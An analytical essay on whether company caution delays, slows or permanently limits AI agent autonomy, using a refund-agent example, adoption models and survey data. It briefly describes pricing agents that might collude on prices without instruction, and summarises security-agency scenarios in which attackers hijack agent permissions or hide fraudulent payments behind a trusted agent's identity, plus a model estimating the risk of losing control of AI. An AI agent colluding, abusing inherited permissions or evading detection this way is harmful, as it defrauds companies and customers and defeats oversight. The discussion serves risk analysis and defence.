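# Whether company caution slows dangerous AI agent autonomy or only delays it

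## What agent autonomy is, and what it would mean to slow it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Most current agents consist of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), a set of written instructions, some memory, and connections to other software. Companies use them to write code, answer customers and keep records up to date, and each company has to decide how much of that work an agent may do without supervision. Some limit this unsupervised work because they distrust the agent, their security staff have not cleared it, or no insurer will cover what it might do. People who study AI risk disagree about whether this restraint will keep dangerous uses of agents rare for a long time or only delay them.

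Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology agency, agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The ability to act matters most for safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, points out that chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can do harm directly.

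### Autonomy as a scale

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving, checking or directing it. A retailer might build an agent to handle refund requests. At first the agent only reads the complaint, looks up the order and writes a recommendation, and a clerk issues the refund. Some months later the retailer lets the agent issue refunds after a clerk approves them. Then the retailer removes the approval step. Each change gives the agent more autonomy, though the underlying model could be the same throughout.

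Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. Several recent frameworks for AI agents have adopted the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user.

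| Level | User's role | What it could look like for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the case and asks the agent to find an order or draft a reply |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent split the case between them, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk for judgement on doubtful points |
| 4 | Approver | The agent runs the case and stops only when stuck or when a refund needs sign-off |
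| 5 | Observer | The agent pays refunds; staff can read the log and switch the agent off |

On this scale, agents that act with human approval can have very different levels of autonomy. If a clerk must approve every refund, the agent has little autonomy, however capable it is. If the clerk sees only refunds above $200, the agent is at level 4. Either company could truthfully report that its agent acts with human approval. Level 4 also has a weakness, because a bored approver may click yes to everything, and Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

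The top of the scale is also unclear. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place some browser agents and some deployed business agents at level 5. The disagreement is probably about how literally one reads level 5, whose original definition leaves the user no control except an emergency off-switch. Some products make it easy to move up the scale. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses configure from templates, require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without approval.

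Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose any of the five levels with the same model, tools and setting. If autonomy simply rose with capability, company caution could not limit it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, apply this idea in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They score each agent once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do, and compare it to an employee who could complete a task alone but still needs a signature. They describe a data-engineering agent that the company rated as highly capable but deliberately held at a lower level. They expect most agents to stay in the lower three of their five levels, where people supervise whatever the agent does.

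### What makes autonomy dangerous

An agent can be highly autonomous and still harmless. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs calculations all day, unsupervised, with access only to a calculator. How much damage an unsupervised agent can do depends on how far its permissions reach, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how soon someone would notice an error.

Some invented figures for the refund agent show how they combine. Suppose it handles 2,000 requests a day and overpays by $40 on one in every hundred. That costs $800 a day. If an accountant spots the pattern the next morning, the retailer has lost about $800; if it comes to light after a 90-day quarter, the loss is $72,000. As a formula:

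loss = requests per day × error rate × cost per error × days until someone stops it − whatever the company recovers

Permissions limit how much each error can cost. An agent that can refund only the original card, and only up to the price of the order, cannot lose much on any one case, while an agent with general access to the payments system can send money anywhere. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, treats permissions as central to the problem. In one of its scenarios, which is similar to the retailer's, a company connects an outside scheduling component to the agent that sorts its customer support tickets, without reviewing what the component may do. An attacker breaks into the component, uses permissions that the agent checked only at start-up, and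 moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Reversibility is distinct from oversight. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that reversibility belongs to the action itself, whoever authorised it. They class payments as hard to undo, along with final submissions and changes to official records. So a refund that a clerk approved is as hard to get back as one that the agent sent alone. The clerk's approval only lowers the number of bad refunds. To make refunds reversible, the retailer would have to change the action, for instance by holding each refund as a pending entry for a day before the money leaves. Reversibility also varies widely between settings. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to version-controlled code as reversible, and an agent's commands to a chemical process as irreversible.

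Agents' errors are harder to notice than clerks' errors, partly because agents work faster than people can check. An attacker can also hide the problem. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker approves payments through a trusted procurement agent, and the logs look normal because every entry carries the agent's own identity.

Autonomy is dangerous when an error or an unintended goal could cause serious harm before anyone stops the agent. Most refund agents are not dangerous in this sense. They can waste money, but a retailer that limits the size of refunds and reads its accounts will survive the loss. An agent with the same level 5 autonomy over a chemical process could do serious harm before anyone stopped it.

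### Who bears the loss

Companies have more reason to avoid some harms than others. If the agent overpays refunds, the retailer loses its own money, sees the loss in its accounts, and will fix the problem without outside pressure. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds or exposes customers' addresses, most of the harm falls on the customers, and the retailer is affected only to the extent that they complain or sue, or regulators act. Sometimes the company even gains from the harm. IMDA warns that pricing agents at rival companies could watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude.

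A single company has even weaker reasons for caution about large-scale harm, meaning harm to very many people or to systems they all depend on. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so past that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. It may also be unable to see the cause. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A flaw in one family could appear at many companies at once, each of which had assessed only its own agent.

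*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that AI companies will not invest in responsible development beyond the point where the money would earn more elsewhere. The argument is about companies that build AI, but it applies equally to a retailer that uses it. Companies are therefore likely to be most cautious about everyday losses and least cautious about the harms that most worry outsiders.

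### Delay, slowing and lasting limits

Deployment caution is a company's choice to withhold, limit or postpone agent autonomy because of risk. It works through reluctance, security review and insurance. Reluctant managers keep a capable agent at a low level of autonomy because they do not trust it with more. In a security review, the company's security staff examine an agent and its permissions before it goes live, and can reject it. When insurers refuse to cover losses that agents cause, or charge more to cover them, the company cuts back autonomy.

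These brakes could have three effects. Delay means companies reach the same autonomy by the same path, but later. Slowing means autonomy spreads at a lower rate, so less of it is in use for a long time. A lasting limit means some uses never become autonomous, or do so only with permanent safeguards. Suppose that, without any caution, the share of refunds that agents pay with no person involved would rise by 25 percentage points a year until it reached 100%.

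| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delay of one year | 25% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing to half the rate | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Lasting limit at 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate a real difficulty. In year 2, delay looks the same as slowing, and the lasting limit looks the same as no caution. Even an excellent survey cannot distinguish the cases in each pair if it is done only once.

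Repeated measurements of agent autonomy could distinguish a delay from slowing or a lasting limit. Under a delay, companies that start late increase autonomy as fast as the early ones did. Under slowing, they increase it more gradually, and the gap between what agents can do and what companies let them do widens for years. Under a lasting limit, autonomy stops rising while agents keep improving. The result also depends on whether one measures total autonomy or only dangerous autonomy. A retailer could automate every refund under $50 and permanently keep a clerk on the large ones, which would raise total autonomy a lot and dangerous autonomy hardly at all.

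A company's stated reasons offer an earlier clue. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore whose case IMDA describes, scored its internal IT requests on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now resolves 60% of requests with no engineer involved. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the last 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software to live systems. That last group looks like a lasting limit. But Dayos explains it by the current maturity of the technology and says it will reconsider as safeguards improve, which makes it a delay with no date attached. The allied agencies' advice has the same shape. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the conclusion that Cybersecurity Dive quoted from their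 guidance asks for resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency "until" security practices and standards mature. A restriction like that turns into a lasting limit only if its condition is never met. (A delay is not worthless, since people can use the time to make agents safer.)

### Who sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them each happen on their own timescale, so large economic effects will take decades. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, even with far more advanced AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now stress that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to be the bottleneck (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). They write that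 slowing can buy valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example.

The opposing view is that competition makes companies less cautious over time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that companies often compete to be first to market rather than safest, and that the need to survive commercially will probably push even the more careful ones to do the same. One anonymous participant among the 272 experts in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went further and expected firms to release models even when they privately thought outsized harm was probable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats competition as a real source of risk, but notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can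 all change the result.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because companies adopt agents slowly for more than one reason. Some of the delay is caution, but much of it may be inertia from old software, long contracts and staff who need retraining. A retailer whose rival has stopped paying clerks to check refunds can drop its own approval step in an afternoon, but it cannot replace a twenty-year-old order database that fast. Competition would therefore reduce caution well before it reduced inertia, and adoption could look slow overall even as companies removed safeguards from the agents they were already running.

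The racing argument fits AI developers best, since the first to a new technology may take most of the reward. It applies less to retailers, because being first to automate refunds does not win a retailer the market. The pressure on a retailer depends on how much money its rival saves, and on whether customers or regulators punish the rival's mistakes. If companies dropped approval steps because rivals had, before their own agents had become any more reliable, that would count against the first view. The second view would be weakened if companies kept paying clerks to approve agents' actions for years after rivals had stopped.

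## When a delay reduces harm and when it only postpones it

If companies adopt AI agents a year later than they otherwise would, the agents may do less total harm, the same amount, or more, depending on how dangerous each agent is by the time it starts work. We can make this relationship precise with a simple mathematical model.

Let a(t) be the number of autonomous agents in use at time t, and h(t) the harm to expect from each of them in a year. The total harm is the product of the two, added up over the whole period:

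H = ∫ a(t) h(t) dt

If a retailer runs 200 agents for a year and each does $700 of damage on average, the total damage that year is $140,000. The average, h, includes rare disasters, so a one in 10,000 chance each year that an agent loses $5 million adds $500 to it.

Delay, slowing and a lasting limit all change a(t), the number of agents. Safeguards such as narrower permissions instead lower h(t), and can do so without changing a(t).

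### The usual shape of adoption

New technologies rarely spread in a straight line. A few people try them, then many people do so quickly, and then the curve flattens as the last adopters come in. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves of this kind to the spread of hybrid seed among American corn farmers, and reduced the differences between regions to an origin, a slope and a ceiling. The curve is

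a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the slope, and m the date at which use reaches half the ceiling. With r = 1, use climbs from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years, and with r = 0.5 it takes eight. A delay raises m, slowing lowers r, and a lasting limit lowers K.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that US regions differed in when they adopted hybrid corn, how fast its use spread and where it levelled off. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Iowa farmers also went from 10% to 90% faster than Alabama farmers. By 1959, hybrids made up close to 100% of the corn in most of the Corn Belt, but their share had levelled off at 30% to 60% in the low-yielding western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota.

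Southern farmers started planting hybrid corn late, but good hybrids for southern conditions only began to appear in the mid-1940s. A late start is therefore weak evidence of caution. Griliches also expected the ceilings on adoption to change when better hybrids arrived, much as Dayos expects to reconsider the IT requests its agent isn't allowed to handle.

Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, linked the timing of a first purchase to the number of people who had already bought, and tested the idea on eleven products. Among people who have not yet bought, the rate of buying is

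p + q × (share who have already bought)

*The Bass Model*, a teaching text on the equation, defines p as the coefficient of innovation and q as the coefficient of imitation. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, holdouts buy at a rate of 2% a year when nobody else has bought, and 22% a year when half the market has. If companies copy one another this way when adopting agents, each one that waits also slows its imitators a little. The equation assumes that the whole market eventually buys, so it can describe a delay or a slowing but doesn't explain why a ceiling might be low.

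### A one-year delay under three assumptions

Suppose a retailer plans to run 100 agents in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, and then retire them all. If it starts a year late, it also finishes a year late, so the agents do the same amount of work either way. An agent working in calendar year 1 does $1,000 of harm.

| Harm per agent | Start in year 1 | Start in year 2 | Ratio |
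|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every two years, whatever companies do | $441,000 | $312,000 | 0.71 |
| Falls only with the retailer's own experience | $440,000 | $440,000 | 1.00 |
| Doubles every two years | $1,183,000 | $1,673,000 | 1.41 |

A delay reduces harm if time alone makes agents safer. If the harm an agent does halves every two years, a one-year delay means every agent starts when it is 0.71 times as harmful (the square root of a half). Total harm is then also 0.71 times as large, whatever the shape of the rollout. A delay of D years multiplies the total by 2^(−D/2), so a two-year delay halves it.

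A retailer's delay reduces harm only if safety improves without the retailer's help. Developers might train models that make fewer mistakes, or security researchers might find better defences. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) make a similar assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society learns whether a disaster is coming simply as time passes, and the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up once people are fairly sure that it is not. The assumption is reasonable for one retailer, which is too small to affect AI research, but weaker for all companies together, because developers find many faults by watching customers use their products.

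**If agents become safer only through use**, a delay does not reduce the total harm. In the table, the retailer's first 100 agent-years cost $1,000 each, the next 200 cost $700 each, and the rest cost $500 each. The retailer goes through the same expensive early agent-years whenever it starts. If h depends only on accumulated experience E, then a(t)dt is dE, and the total becomes ∫ h(E) dE, which does not depend on the timing.

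This would be true of faults that arise when an agent works in a particular company, with odd product codes and customers' ways of complaining that no laboratory has. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users of its Claude models were more likely to get successful responses. This is consistent with people learning through use, although those who stay with a tool may also have been better at it from the start.

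The need to learn by use can even be a reason to adopt a technology sooner. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers a government that can find out whether an AI technology is harmful only if people use it. Suppose using it brings a benefit of 1 a year and, if it is harmful, damage of 3 a year. If it can be used for only one year, the government should allow it only if the chance of harm is below one in three. Now suppose it can be used for two years, and the first year reveals whether it is harmful. A harmful technology causes a net loss of 2 before the government withdraws it, and a harmless one brings a benefit of 1 in each year. Ignoring discounting, the trial is now worthwhile if the chance of harm is below one in two.

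The argument depends on being able to reverse adoption. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should move more slowly than it would if it could not learn more, while a pessimistic one may still want some early use to learn from it.

**If agents become more harmful as they become more capable**, the delay increases harm. Every agent is 1.41 times as harmful when it starts, and the retailer makes its beginner's mistakes with the stronger version. A better refund agent makes fewer mistakes, but companies are likely to give it wider permissions, and an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from a disaster is proportional to the technology's capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, likewise assumes that the danger of losing control of AI rises with capability. Neither work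 measures the relationship.

These processes can run at the same time. If better safeguards halve the harm every two years while growing capability doubles it, the two cancel out and a delay doesn't change the harm. The balance probably differs by type of harm. Wrong refunds should become rarer because developers compete to eliminate them, while severe harms could become more likely. The same delay could then reduce a retailer's losses and increase the danger to everyone else.

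Running fewer agents reduces harm more dependably than deploying them later. If the retailer ran half as many agents throughout, total harm would halve whether agents became safer or more dangerous over time. If only experience made them safer, harm would fall by about 40%, from $440,000 to $265,000, because the retailer would give up its safest agent-years and keep the more harmful early ones. A safeguard that halved the harm per agent would halve total harm under every assumption in the table.

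### Holding back use and holding back development

A retailer that waits has no power over what AI developers do in the meantime. Gan studies a different kind of delay, in which a leading developer stops making its models more capable. The model gives a test for whether one more month of this is worth having:

knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead > danger of standing still

The left side is large early on, when a little safety research protects against everything that follows. The right side grows as models become more dangerous just to run.

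Gan's numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about an 18-month sprint that begins when AI can automate software engineering. In the group's example, a full-speed sprint has a 75% chance of ending with people permanently losing control of AI. If safety research keeps its usual share of computing power, a month's pause is valuable at the start of the sprint and harmful after month 15.9. If the developer instead gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, learning runs at half speed and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8. If the developer moves the freed power into safety research, pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. These dates are only as reliable as the group's judgments, but their order follows from the logic of the test.

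The retailer is better off while it waits because it has no agents running that could cause harm, but it is worse off when it starts because it will buy whatever developers are then selling.

### Starting late and catching up

A company that starts late may catch up, although the worked example assumed that it stays late. Ryan and Gross recorded in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that hybrid seed went from experimental to nearly universal in Iowa in a little over ten years, although some farmers used it ten years before others. According to Griliches, almost all farmers began by planting it on a small part of their land, but those who started very late planted a larger share on their first try.

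AI makes catching up easier in one respect, because a late company starts with better models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of corporate adoption, adds that systems built early may capture only part of later progress. Ordinary chatbot use also shows signs of converging, and Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that Claude use per person would even out across American states in two to five years if the trend held. The same may not be true of companies, though, and Alabama's farmers adopted hybrid corn late and then slowly, because it was less profitable there.

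In the retailer's case, catching up would mean running no agents in year 1 and then joining the original plan, with 200 agents in year 2 and 400 in year 3. The retailer avoids all $100,000 of year 1's harm, which is 23% of the total if agents grow safer with time and only 8% if they grow more dangerous. If harm depends on the retailer's experience instead, the delay avoids $50,000, because the retailer still makes its beginner's mistakes and avoids only the harm from the last 100 agent-years.

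So a late starter that catches up usually does only slightly less harm than an early one. If harm doubles every two years and the missing year of practice makes the retailer's agents 10% more harmful in years 2 and 3, the extra $108,000 in harm would cancel the saving from the delay. A retailer that goes straight to unsupervised refunds also skips the stage in which clerks catch the agents' errors.

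### Learning from other companies' mistakes

Cautious companies can get some of the benefit of that practice from earlier adopters. If an early adopter finds that its agent pays the same refund twice whenever a customer writes in twice, a later one can fix the fault before deploying its own agent. Waiting then reduces harm for the later company, even though companies as a whole reduce harm only by using agents. This benefit disappears if every company waits for another to go first.

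Companies that wait can learn about common errors from early adopters much more easily than they can learn about rare ones. If agents cause one serious failure per 1,000 agent-years on average, early adopters with 100 agent-years of use have about a 10% chance of having seen one, and even with 700 agent-years the chance is only about half. A clean record among a few early adopters is therefore poor evidence about disasters, though it is good evidence about daily mistakes. Companies also have reasons to publicise their savings and keep quiet about their failures, so imitators may give agents the same autonomy without hearing what went wrong.

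Waiting for evidence has a further drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later difficulty to the groups that gather around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

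A retailer that lets an AI agent issue refunds can restore human approval in an afternoon as long as it still employs clerks who know how to judge them. If the clerks left two years ago, it would have to hire and train new ones, and it may have promised customers instant refunds by then. Delaying agent autonomy keeps such changes easy for longer, but companies may learn little about what needs changing if nobody uses agents during the delay.

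Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct later, an approach that Genus and Stirling review critically in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model. In it, people learn both from scaling a technology up and from the passage of time, since some side effects take time to appear. When companies do not bear all the harm they cause, the policy with the best worst-case result is for a regulator to cap how far the technology may spread in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The result favours a slow rollout over a long wait followed by a rush, because the rush leaves no time to learn from use.

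For a delay to be worth having, most of the following must happen while it lasts:

- Somebody does safety work that would otherwise have come too late. A company that just leaves its agent project in a drawer adds nothing.
- The work still protects against the stronger agents on sale when the delay ends. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the outset with extra safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if all the knowledge carries over to later models, but by 44 if half of it goes stale.
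- Companies test agents on a small scale, where they can undo the results. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators choose between immediate release and a contained trial, and use what the trial shows to release the system or withdraw it.
- Early adopters tell others about their failures, including the near misses, and the companies that are waiting change their plans as a result.
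- The company keeps enough trained staff to take the work back.
- Managers settle in advance what evidence would justify each increase in autonomy, so that they do not make up for lost time in one jump.

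## How much autonomy companies give their agents

Companies' reluctance to give agents autonomy is hard to measure because companies rarely publish a decision to keep an approval step. Official statistics count the companies that use AI but mostly do not separate agents from chatbots. Interviews with the engineers behind working agents provide much more direct evidence, but each study covers only a few dozen systems.

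### How many companies use AI, and how many use agents

About a fifth of American companies use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter, from a government paper based on the same survey. The share is 37% among companies with 250 or more employees and around 14% among retailers.

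In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives national figures ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that 35% of businesses of that size used AI in June 2026, nearly three times the share in September 2023. Only a tenth of those users said they used AI extensively.

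All these numbers are sensitive to wording. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". By that measure, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any business function" instead, and by the end of the year the share was about 18%. The rate for manufacturers more than doubled, presumably because they use AI more in their offices than on their production lines.

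Surveys of executives give far higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census Bureau's 18% with the 78% from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior managers. The 18% is the share of companies that use AI, whereas the 78% is the share of the workforce whose employer uses it. If there were nine shops with 10 employees each and one chain with 910, and only the chain used AI, 10% of the companies would use it but 91% of the workers would have an employer that does.

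Differences of this kind probably aren't the biggest reason for the gap, although Allen thinks they are. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census Bureau's answers by employment and got 32%, so weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points. Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure, while people answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial use. The bureau's figure is also weakened by a low response rate, as only about 10% of the businesses it contacted replied to the AI questions that Bonney and colleagues analysed.

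Companies that sell software have a commercial interest in high adoption figures, but their methods also differ. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts adoption among American businesses at 46.6%, based on their spending. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, and companies that use them are probably more digital than average. In an industry survey covered by IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one part of the business, and about two in ten organisations were "scaling" coding agents. Scaling doesn't show how much autonomy the agents have, because a company can give a coding agent to a thousand engineers and still have them approve every change.

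Figures on agents alone are rare. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), found that 16% used AI between February and May 2025, and that 7% of those users, or about 1% of all businesses, had agentic AI. This estimate is uncertain because few of the people researchers later interviewed at length had heard the term "agentic AI", and fewer could define it.

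The same survey includes a rough measure of supervision. Two thirds of the businesses using AI reported significant human input or checking of its output, and only 2% reported none. But few had a set procedure for this. Usually the employee who had asked the AI for something was also responsible for checking the output. If those employees stopped reading carefully, a company could lose much of its oversight without any manager deciding to remove it.

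### How far agents run before a person steps in

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, went to the people who build agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, of which 86 concerned systems that were in production or in a pilot with real users. Of these deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. (A step here is one action in a chain, such as looking something up or calling another program.)

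Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance and let the agent work only within it. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it has freedom only within each task. Another investigates software failures but can only read the live systems, not change them, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sealed test environment where automatic checks screened its output before it reached the real system.

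Interviewees also said they preferred to deploy agents internally first, because errors there had less serious consequences and a colleague could step in. Just over half of the deployed agents mainly served the company's own employees. When agents dealt with outsiders, teams tended to set the sequence of actions in advance and require human approval at critical points.

Every survey question was optional, and only 60 respondents answered the one about steps, which produced the headline figure. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%. The sample was also not random, because the researchers recruited respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and their own networks. They warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They received gifts of funding from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which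 sell AI products. If the funding influenced the results, it probably pushed them towards reporting more autonomy.

A count of steps is also an imperfect measure of caution, because it doesn't distinguish short tasks from tight limits. The refund agent that reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the policy and writes a recommendation takes four steps, and would fall into the lowest group even if the retailer had never worried about it. A low count doesn't guarantee safety either, since an agent can send a payment in one step. Some of the limits were clearly deliberate, though. Interviewees said steps were capped because the problems were complex, agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs took time. Research prototypes in the full survey ran for considerably longer.

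These agents ran on models that are now old. Ten of the 20 teams said they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, or OpenAI's o3. The study describes well how companies handled agents in 2025, but its step counts are a poor guide to today's.

### Human review as the bottleneck

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, May 2026) is a smaller study of software engineering, the field where agents are most established. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies and rates each company from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice it used in production.

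| Level | Practice | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use AI tools on their own initiative | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides AI assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle specific, bounded tasks | 4 |
| 3 | People direct several agents that pass work to one another | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general goal | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software themselves | 0 |

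The scale measures how deeply a company has built AI into its work, which overlaps with autonomy but is not the same thing. Still, no participant described an agent that completed a whole stage of software production alone. All four companies at level 2 required human verification, and a safety-regulated one used two people for each code review. The sample probably overstates AI adoption across industry, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and got people who already paid attention to AI. Companies in the project's research centre partly funded the work.

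In four of the 12 companies, engineers had built more than the company was using. One safety-regulated company had an experimental set of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, judged how severe each would be and produced a table of safety requirements. The company could not use the agents for safety-related work without documented limits on their behaviour, and nobody could provide such limits for a system that may answer the same question differently twice. An engineer there said that to use a tool in a safety-related field, "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses".

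In other cases, the problem was that agents lacked information. Companies keep their knowledge in many places, some of it in languages and formats that no public model has trained on, and an agent that sees only part of it will produce work that looks right but is wrong. Somebody has to read the code, because tests can show that it runs but not that it does what the customer wanted. Two participants said that for some complex or niche tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking and fixing the AI's.

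Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call human review both the trusted gate and the bottleneck. Suppose a team can properly read 20 changes a day and its agents produce 60. The team can let 40 changes wait, in which case review slows the agents down. Or it can read all 60 at a third of the usual depth, which formally keeps the approval step but gives the agents more autonomy in practice. The study documents the pressure on review but does not establish how often companies respond by reviewing less carefully.

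### Why autonomy is low

A company may supervise its refund agent because it fears a lawsuit, because the agent gets one refund in five wrong, because the order records are disorganized, or because nobody has had time to redesign the refund department. All four reasons lead to the same low autonomy, but only the fear of a lawsuit is clearly deployment caution. Supervising an agent because of its errors is partly caution, but an agent that fails that often also needs a clerk to get the job done.

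Fear of harm ranks low among the barriers to adopting AI in general. DSIT asked businesses what prevented them from adopting AI, or had in the past, and then how significant each barrier was. Multiplying the percentage that named a barrier by the percentage of those that called it significant gives the share of all businesses for which it was a significant barrier.

| Barrier | Named it | Of those, called it significant | Both |
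|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| No suitable tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| Cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

In its summary, DSIT stresses that businesses rated ethical concerns the most significant barrier, but this is true only of the minority that had such concerns. Interviewees who spoke of ethical concerns tended to mean the loss of jobs and human contact rather than damage from a malfunctioning system. Most businesses with doubts about trusting AI said these doubts had neither stopped nor delayed them.

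Other official surveys had similar results. In the ONS figures for June 2026, 41% of businesses with ten or more employees reported no barrier in the previous three months, and the rest cited a lack of expertise more often than regulation or employees' worries. According to JBizNews, nearly 82% of American firms with fewer than five employees told the Census Bureau that AI was not applicable to them. Caution seems a little stronger in the EU. In Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a lack of skills is the most common barrier, at 70.3%, but uncertainty about legal consequences comes second and data protection third.

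These answers are mostly about chatbots, and they explain why companies do not adopt AI rather than why they supervise it. A business that buys a chatbot but is cautious enough to check everything it writes has no reason to report in a survey that fear delayed the purchase.

For agents, the best evidence again comes from Pan and colleagues, who asked builders to rank five groups of challenges. Only 29 people with deployed agents answered. Technical performance, which includes reliability, came first for 38% of them (about eleven people), compliance and user trust for 17% (about five), and transparency and governance, which includes who is liable for an agent's decisions, for 3% (one). Interviewees likewise said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and relied on the same restrictions, such as read-only access, for what security they had.

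The survey may understate how much liability matters. The respondents were engineers, who see an agent's faults every day but probably hear about legal concerns far less often. Their agents had also already been approved for use, so the survey left out any agent that a company's lawyers had blocked outright. It is therefore better evidence of why deployed agents have little autonomy than of why other agents never reach deployment.

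Caution can also make agents less reliable. Several of the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied would not let confidential data leave their premises, so they often had to run a smaller model on their own computers. These models were less capable than the large ones available over the internet and needed more checking. An engineer at such a company would list poor performance as the obstacle, even though it resulted from a decision about risk.

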